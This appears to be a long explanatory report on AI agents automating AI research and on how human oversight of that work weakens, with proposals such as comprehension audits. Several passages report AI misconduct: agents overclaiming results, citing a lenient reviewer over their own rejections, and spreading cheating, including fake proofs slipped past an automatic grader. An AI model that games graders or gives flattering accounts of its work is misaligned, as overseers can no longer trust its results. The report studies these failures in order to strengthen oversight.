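Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. If, for example, the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times the combined hours of two people working a 40-hour week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

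People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents earned a nearly perfect score, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score turned out to be an imperfect guide to what Anthropic wanted to know. Someone still had to ask whether the method worked on the models the company meant to supervise, because the score couldn't show that.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good research taste, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would then spend most of their time on the small fraction of the work that sets direction, and each person would direct far more work than before. Their mistakes would also do more damage. A researcher who trusts a misleading result might once have wasted a month of their own work, but could now send dozens of agents in the wrong direction.

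### Research without one

The best published test of open-ended research by AI agents comes from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that CRUX researchers set agents long, realistic tasks, document any human help and publish the logs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work.

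They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model built for tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, rented chips for experiments, and full web access.

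The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews, and they recognised several of the agents' hypotheses as close to their own first ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor papers to five recurring failures:

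- The agents misjudged what a publishable answer required. They dismissed hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without changing the research. When AI reviewers objected to the design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
- They didn't back out of dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards.
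- They managed time and money badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of these failures. But the sample is tiny, with two papers and five runs including pilots. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues add that it is unclear how much of the work at leading labs depends on open-ended questions. If most of it consists of improving a known score, the weak-to-strong project is the better guide to what agents can take over.

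AI reviewers in the study had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the human graders also knew which flaws were fatal. One AI reviewer noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that no better one existed, and the human expert called the same inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". But the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI reviewer built into the agents' own setup did reject every draft, though Kirgis and colleagues warn that it might have rejected a good paper too.

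Agents can write unreliable conclusions even when their experiments run correctly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 research runs by eight models. The agent overclaimed in 78 percent of runs, and its conclusions didn't match the methods in a similar share. The most common failure, found in 82.5 percent of runs, was that the agent recognised a problem but didn't correct it. Some of the models were weak, so the rates may be lower at a leading lab. Even so, it would be unwise to let an agent decide which of its own results to trust.

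### A judgement about how fast AI is speeding up research

For Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's leaders had to judge whether AI was speeding up research enough to cross a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the policy's July version. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

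No instrument measures this directly, so people have to choose a measure of capability and a baseline period, then estimate what would have happened without AI.

The public report, which covered models up to 15 July, rated the risk from automated research as low and concluded that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

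METR's reviewers also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

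When METR found in November that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, METR and Anthropic disagreed very little about the number. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a safe summary.

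They disagreed mainly about how to handle the uncertainty. An early-warning threshold is meant to warn before the danger arrives, which is a reason to treat a near miss as a crossing. On the other hand, a company that declared a crossing whenever one seemed plausible would be using a lower threshold than the one it had published. Both positions are defensible, but readers of the public report couldn't weigh them because it included the conclusion and left out the uncertainty behind it.

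Later statements were closer to METR's view. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's account of progress up to October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

### The evidence behind the judgement

METR's reviewers compared what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately and judged whether the evidence supported the wording, which no benchmark could do. They had done this before, in May, when METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

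This check was slow and depended on Anthropic's permission. The November review appeared 12 weeks after the Risk Report, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. METR had assessed the unrestricted version of that model, Mythos 5.1, before release, but from much less evidence. That preliminary assessment (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

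The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude reviewed the Risk Report in 24 minutes, had access to internal documents, and pointed out its own conflict of interest. At two minutes a page, a person would need more than six hours to read the 186-page published report, before opening any of the documents behind it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it hadn't.

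An AI review this quick is a useful addition because a company can run it on every draft. It can't replace METR's work, because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models and the question was how much those models were contributing to research.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November, the leaders of several AI companies publicly disagreed about whether people should ever give up such decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that the dispute was over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believed that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according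 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

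Amodei opposes letting AI govern people, but he thinks more independence for AI is desirable in many cases when it carries out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. But Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he also saw a possible case for limiting AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

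Setting the direction of AI research doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line, because choosing what to train next is a task inside a company but may affect people who had no say in it. The companies' plans differ less than their leaders' statements. OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. In the reported statements, none of the executives said how much of the evidence a person must examine for a decision to count as human.

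### Deciding from a summary

Executives relied on summaries long before AI wrote them, but the person who wrote the summary had usually done some of the work or could ask someone who had. When AI agents run the experiments, analyse the results and write the report, executives may have nobody to ask who has seen the evidence independently.

Suppose an agent runs 40 experiments and recommends three to a research director, who picks one. The director has made a real choice, but the agent has already rejected the other 37. If one of those showed that a new training method makes models more deceptive, the director would hear of it only if the agent reported it.

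Something similar happened in the CRUX study. One of the AI reviewing tools was far more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports as important context, although their own reviewer had rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents were hiding anything. But a manager who read only the final reports would have had a more favorable view of the work than one who read the logs.

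Public documents can also leave out AI's part in the work. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't find this contribution in the 81-page system card.

Faster research also leaves less time for each decision. If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, as METR thinks likely, Cotra estimates that it must be multiplying researchers' work by perhaps ten, and calls the figure very uncertain. Progress also comes from more training compute, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply researchers' work by about four to nine. Cotra raises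 this to ten because new ideas get harder to find. A director who used to spend an hour on each result would have six minutes if ten times as many arrived.

A person who decides from AI-written summaries can still say no, and OpenAI's pause in July showed that people there will do so. Whether the decision also works as a safety check depends on what else the person can see. An executive who can open the logs, question a tester who ran some of the experiments by hand, and commission an outside review has a reasonable chance of catching a misleading summary. An executive who has only the summary can reject a model that the AI describes as dangerous, but would probably approve one whose faults the AI had missed.

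People will therefore likely stop judging which results to trust well before they stop approving releases. Judging each result takes hours of reading, and the number of results is growing quickly. Approving a release takes one signature every few weeks, so a company can easily keep a person in that role after people have stopped examining the results.

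## Why a check can lose its substance while its form remains

A company can keep a person signing off on releases because releases are rare. Other checks come up thousands of times a day, and some never had a formal sign-off. Five differences help explain why some human checks have weakened sooner than others: how much there is to check, how easily a program can check it, what is lost by waiting for a person, how visible errors are, and whether a rule requires a human. This explanation fits the known cases but is untested, because most roles differ in several of these ways at once and no study has separated the effects.

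### What makes some checks empty sooner

Volume matters most where agents greatly increase the number of items to check. An agent can write a hundred thousand training examples overnight, more than anyone can read by morning. Agents don't multiply release decisions this way. A company that ships a model every ten weeks makes about five such decisions a year, and its executives could spend several days on each.

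Companies also hand over a check sooner when a program can test whether the work succeeded. When Claude traced thousands of crashing training jobs to one debugging setting, a program could detect whether each trial crashed. No program can reliably test whether a new DNA design would work, so Anthropic still pays biologists to grade such answers. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that overseeing work takes less effort than producing it where an automatic check exists. But judging whether a proof is valid takes mathematical knowledge that readers must first develop. Replacing a human check with a good automatic test may do little harm if the test measures the right thing.

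Waiting for a person wastes a lot of time when an agent can't continue without an answer. If an agent works for two minutes between permission prompts and the user takes a minute to reply, it sits idle a third of the time. Overnight, it stops at the first prompt. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. A research director who takes two days to choose the next project holds up less work, since agents can run other experiments in the meantime.

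An engineer soon notices a crashed training cluster, even at a company where agents do the routine repairs, but a grading error may go unnoticed. One such error, which exposed models' reasoning to Anthropic's reward code, affected several models before the company disclosed it. When errors stay hidden, a company can drop a human check, see no change in its results, and conclude that it never needed the check.

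Finally, a rule can require a human check. Many code repositories block a change until a person approves it, so someone has to change the settings to remove that person. Usually no rule requires people to read training examples, so they can stop without anyone deciding that they should. In some industries, rules also cover what the person must know, and Bodkin and colleagues cite those for nuclear operators, medicine manufacturers and people responsible for financial statements. The EU's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk AI systems to be able to understand the systems' abilities and limits, but it is vague about how well.

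A rule can require a person's approval without giving them what they need to review the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely formal unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to examine it, and the power to change the result. An engineer with forty pull requests waiting has the authority but too little time, while an executive may have time but see only an AI-written summary instead of the evidence. People who must approve more work than they can read are likely to sign off without examining it. If no rule requires their approval, the human check can disappear completely.

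### Overload and deference

Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for code review and receives 40 changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. If agents then raise the number to 160, each change gets seven and a half minutes. The team still spends the same hours, follows the same rule and approves every change. The fall in comments per line in open-source AI projects is consistent with reviewers having less time for each change.

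Reviewers may also stop looking because the AI is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. If an AI reviewer judges 98 changes in 100 correctly, a person who always agrees with it will also be right 98 percent of the time. Someone who spends half an hour on each change and spots every mistake will find one every 25 hours on average. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99.5 percent, finding a mistake takes 100 hours. Each improvement makes careful reading less rewarding, although the remaining mistakes may be just as serious.

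*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence of the shortcuts people take when they judge AI output. Some users treat a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers have assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests, and that an agent will do what its plan describes. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A reviewer who opens a change and first sees that the AI found no problems is therefore more likely to agree.

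Accountability can counteract this. Bodkin and colleagues report that in experiments published by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, people who felt accountable for a decision did more to verify it and were less prone to automation bias. A named approver may therefore be more careful than an anonymous one, but only if that person feels answerable, and an engineer whose approvals nobody questions may not. Accountability also doesn't give approvers time to read what they approve, and without that time it may only determine whom to blame. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who must answer for a system they can't understand or control.

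### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) warns that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. An engineer who no longer repairs ordinary crashes may have to start with one the agents could not fix. The warning applies to checking as well as to emergency repairs.

Research on airline pilots provides some evidence of this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites work on how flight deck automation erodes their fine-motor flying skills. Code reviewers depend more on understanding than on manual skill, so experiments with programmers are more relevant.

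Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A random half worked with an AI assistant that could write complete answers, and the rest worked by hand. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested how well they could find errors, read code and understand concepts, all of which a reviewer must do.

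The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that developers without AI learned by making and fixing more mistakes.

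The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports six patterns:

| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
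| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent, while the other twelve averaged about 69 percent, slightly better than those who worked by hand. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

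Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learn something new, so their results don't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know. This distinction matters less than it might seem at an AI lab, where even an engineer with fifteen years' experience is a beginner with a data pipeline that an agent wrote last week. But participants took the quiz straight after the task, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those in use now. Nobody has repeated the experiment over months with senior staff and current agents.

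Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the person and how they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse than others once the help was removed, though they may already have been struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions. If leading labs hire mostly people like these competitors, their staff may be less vulnerable than the junior developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

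*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage data mostly record people using skills they already have. OpenAI's charts of agent use, for example, couldn't show whether its newer engineers are learning to find faults. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups.

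### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, users must pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than they can follow. Users tire of approval prompts and stop paying close attention. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge that would help them notice mistakes.

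Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose an agent sometimes lists its doubts and sometimes gives a short, confident summary, and tired users approve the confident version more often. A developer who treats approval as a sign of success would train the next agent to express fewer doubts, and users would then find its work even easier to approve. They present this as a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened at any company.

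Their claim combines fatigue and loss of skill, which develop at different speeds. Fatigue can set in within an hour. In Anthropic's permission experiment, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on, but a break might have restored their attention. Loss of skill takes longer and requires practice to reverse. The evidence for fatigue is fairly direct, while much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from people's own reports or from studies of other activities. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but we can infer little from that about engineers reviewing code.

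Automation can also make oversight easier, as Chan and colleagues point out. They compare AI oversight tools to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software without following every instruction the computer executes. Developers may understand less about the machine but still control what the program does.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts while its user is still trying to keep up. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools alone can cure fatigue or make up for missing expertise. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated the abilities this would require.

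These replies are good reasons not to rely on an exhausted person. They are weaker reasons to keep a person in every check, because Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. The case for human attention is stronger where nobody has measured how well the automated check works, or where nobody thought to test for that kind of fault.

### A minimum level of understanding

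Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask how much a person must understand for oversight to mean anything. They describe a widening gap between what people can accomplish with AI and what they understand about the work. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the minimum understanding that someone in a particular role needs in order to do three things:

- Verify an answer by looking for contradictions and unsupported steps, not just judging whether it sounds right.
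- Reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails.
- Recognise when the task has gone beyond safe limits and someone needs to stop it.

Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. An alert engineer might notice that a monitoring system has stopped receiving long logs but not know which change caused it. That engineer can detect the problem but can't reconstruct how it happened, and paying more attention wouldn't help. The threshold doesn't require people to do all the work by hand. A software engineer could forget the syntax of a command and still know which conditions must always hold and how the program might fail.

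They also predict that oversight will collapse abruptly once understanding falls too far. While the AI works, it covers for what people no longer know, and the loss becomes apparent only when something unusual goes wrong. The paper offers no data of its own to locate such a threshold, but a simple calculation shows how a gradual loss of knowledge could have a sudden effect. Suppose an engineer can diagnose a fault only by knowing ten separate facts about a system, and knows each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of knowing all ten is

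chance of diagnosis = *p*¹⁰

At *p* = 0.95 the chance of a diagnosis is about 60 percent, and at *p* = 0.80 it is about 11 percent. A fall of about a sixth in the engineer's knowledge therefore cuts that chance by more than four-fifths. But the curve is smooth and has no natural cut-off, so a company that set a minimum would have to choose one, much as an examiner chooses a pass mark.

The calculation also shows why a minimum for each individual could be misleading. If two engineers each know 80 percent of the facts, and their gaps are unrelated, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of them knows any given fact, and about a 66 percent chance that together they know all ten. Lin and colleagues recognise that understanding can be spread across a team, but this helps only if the engineers talk to each other. When a team stops holding office hours because agents answer the questions,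 its members may know as much as before but be worse at solving a problem together.

The strongest objection is that better AI could make human understanding unnecessary. Lin and colleagues reply that people get less practice when there are fewer failures, which leaves them less prepared for rare and serious ones. That is true, but it doesn't show that people would handle those failures better than another AI system would. Showing that would require comparing the two on faults the original system missed.

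### Records that count approvals

Companies' ordinary records wouldn't reveal whether staff had fallen below such a minimum. A repository stores who approved a change and when, but not what the approver understood. Formal certification wouldn't reveal it either. Bodkin and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates covering model development under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the systems they build.

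Asking reviewers to confirm that they understood a change wouldn't solve the problem either. *Ascertaining Learning* cites studies that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they understood technical material and their actual understanding, with the least competent judging themselves least accurately. A box labelled "I understand this change" would therefore mostly record reviewers' confidence, which might be misplaced.

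### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Adding a human reviewer to an AI one can help a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose agents produce 1,000 faulty changes. The AI reviewer reads all of them and misses 300. A person who reads a faulty change misses the fault 40 percent of the time. The share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = *a* × (1 − *r* + *rh*)

where *a* is the AI's miss rate, *r* is the share of changes the person reads, and *h* is how often the person misses a fault that the AI has also missed. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, *h* is 0.4. When the person reads everything, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent. When the person reads a random fifth, it rises to 0.3 × 0.88, or 26.4 percent.

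Now suppose that the person tends to miss the same faults as the AI, so that *h* is 0.8. The person can still miss 40 percent of all faults, by doing better on the ones the AI catches. The number of faults that nobody catches then changes as follows:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads every change | 120 | 240 |
| Person reads a fifth | 264 | 288 |
| No person reads any | 300 | 300 |

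A person who reads everything and whose errors are independent of the AI's catches 180 faults that the AI missed. If the person reads only a fifth as much and their errors are correlated with the AI's, they catch 12. The person's overall skill is the same in both cases, and both satisfy a policy that requires "AI review plus human review."

Human and AI reviewers' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because subtle faults are hard for anyone to see. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of reviewers on 1,000 real bugs, people missed half and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, about 14 percent of the bugs would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was 17.9 percent. The human reviewers had not seen Claude's findings. A person who reads the AI's verdict first may share more of its errors.

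### AI checkers that influence one another

A company could try to make up for lost human review by adding AI reviewers. Three reviewers that each miss 30 percent of faults would together miss only 2.7 percent if their errors were independent, but 30 percent if they always missed the same faults. Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, and agents that communicate can also pick up one another's behaviour.

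OpenAI's July incident suggested that cheating could spread this way, but it couldn't establish the cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the unauthorised message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive to what they read there. The foundation found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

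tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which cheating did spread. Agents were working on mathematical proofs when one found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The group had solved 37 problems honestly, but once the trick spread through a shared library, agents cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others, filing complaints or proposing stronger checks. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

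Counting several connected AI checkers as independent is therefore risky. Suppose each of three checkers has a separate 2 percent chance of cheating. All three would then cheat about 8 times in a million. If instead one cheated 2 percent of the time, and each of the others then had a 40 percent chance of copying it, all three would cheat about 3 times in a thousand, or 400 times as often. These percentages are invented, and agents reviewing others' work may copy one another less than agents trying to finish a task.

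## Proposals for measuring and keeping human checks

Approval records don't show what the approver understood, and connected AI checkers can fail together, so a company needs another way to tell whether its checks still work. Researchers have proposed new measurements, oral examinations for staff, and software proofs that people don't need to read. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to report their practices.

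### Measuring the checking that people still do

In the paper that defined the oversight gap, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research. One would measure how researchers spend their day. Software would sort their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments and reviewing AI-generated work, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each.

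That share is hard to interpret without knowing how much work there was to review. Suppose 50 researchers each work 40 hours a week, spend a tenth of that time on review, and check 400 changes, which allows half an hour for each. If agents raise the number of changes to 2,000 and the researchers double their reviewing time, the metric rises from 10 to 20 percent, but each change gets only 12 minutes. The software also can't distinguish careful reading from a window left open, and it doesn't record thinking people do away from the screen. Staff may object to the surveillance.

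Another metric would trace defects back to the reviews that missed them. A company would take a random sample of agents' output, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record who or what reviewed it, which defects were found, how serious they were, and how long they took to find. This would measure the oversight gap directly, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than their other measures of oversight in everyday work. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis.

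A simple comparison of defect rates could mislead as well. Suppose people review the 200 riskiest changes and miss defects in 20 of them, or 10 percent. AI alone reviews 800 routine changes and misses defects in 16, or 2 percent. Human review would look five times worse, even though people reviewed the riskier changes. To compare the two fairly, the company would have to choose at random which changes people review.

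Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests of whether a company's oversight would notice a problem that someone had planted on purpose.

Two of their other metrics would be easier to start with. When signing off on a major decision, such as launching a training run, staff could fill in a short survey on whether AI had supplied the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, but the answers could still reveal that an executive makes decisions from AI-written summaries. A company could also list which actions its agents may take and which need a person's approval. The list would show where an approval rule is missing, but not whether people read what they approve.

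The leading labs publish little of this. OpenAI's September account covers agents' use, success rates and need for human intervention, but has no figures for how researchers divide their time, how many defects escape review, or how often staff notice planted problems. Anthropic reports how much of its research is done by AI and how well people can oversee agents' actions. Its test of an automated reviewer on past incidents comes closest to counting escaped defects, but the test didn't compare human and automated review. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company says what level of any metric would make it slow down.

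Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. Outsiders often can't check what companies report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal evaluations and a staff survey.

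### Asking staff to explain their work

Even with complete and honest figures, a company wouldn't know when to stop. If the time spent on review fell from 20 percent to 12 percent, nobody could say whether that was dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to supply a stopping rule. Staff explain to independent auditors what they have built, and if they can't, the work halts until they can.

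An audit covers a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It might be a new training recipe, an added dataset or a finished experiment, and it can include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn what they hadn't already understood. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions on their behalf. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important part.

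The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process behind the team's decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

Auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. A team with a gap in a less critical area, perhaps because a colleague has left, gets a conditional pass and must close the gap by a deadline. A team fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area.

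After a failure, the company must pause the contribution and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place until it rules.

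Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case. A five-person team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, and the team's records show a review of every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first because of the filled-in scores, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

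In a second invented case, an engineer has dismissed a strange test result for poor reasons but understands the test and can discuss what remains unknown. That team passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous. A team can pass even when it is wrong, because the audits check for lost understanding.

### How many audits a company would need

If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *d* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

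*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up to a whole number. For 99 percent detection at a failure rate of 25 percent, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or −4.6052 / −0.2877, which comes to 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so the auditors need 17.

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for a quarter. Rarer failures take many more audits to find. At a failure rate of 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 audits give only a 58 percent chance.

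The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If auditors recognised only four in five, they would find failures in 20 percent of contributions when the true rate was 25 percent, and they would need 21 audits instead of 17. A clean record also doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if 16 percent of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing.

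Random audits can reveal a general loss of understanding, but they probably won't find a particular faulty change. If a lab completed 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 audits would cover fewer than 2 percent of them. Auditors would therefore also choose some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as a sharp rise in a team's output while its review comments decline.

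No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 10 percent. Two outside auditors would together spend about 1,000 hours on the pilot. Lab staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings, plus time to brief the auditors and set up their access. For comparison, the staffing that METR reported for its recent assessment of Anthropic comes to roughly 1,100 hours.

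The pilot would test whether auditors agree and can prepare in the time allowed. Failing an audit wouldn't stop a team's work. If the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work or the audits had missed the problem. The pilot also wouldn't show whether teams that pass catch more faults than teams that fail. To find that out, a company would have to combine the grades with a record of escaped defects.

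Once the audits became binding, failing one could delay a valuable release, which would matter much more than the hours spent on the audit. That risk would give teams a strong reason to understand their work, but it would also give executives a strong reason to weaken the audits.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues do not require staff to know more about a model's inner workings than the field does. Nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do, so a stricter requirement might fail every team. A team need not explain why a model became more deceptive, but it must know what data it used, what the code does and how it measured the change. People could reasonably expect researchers to know that much before agents wrote the code.

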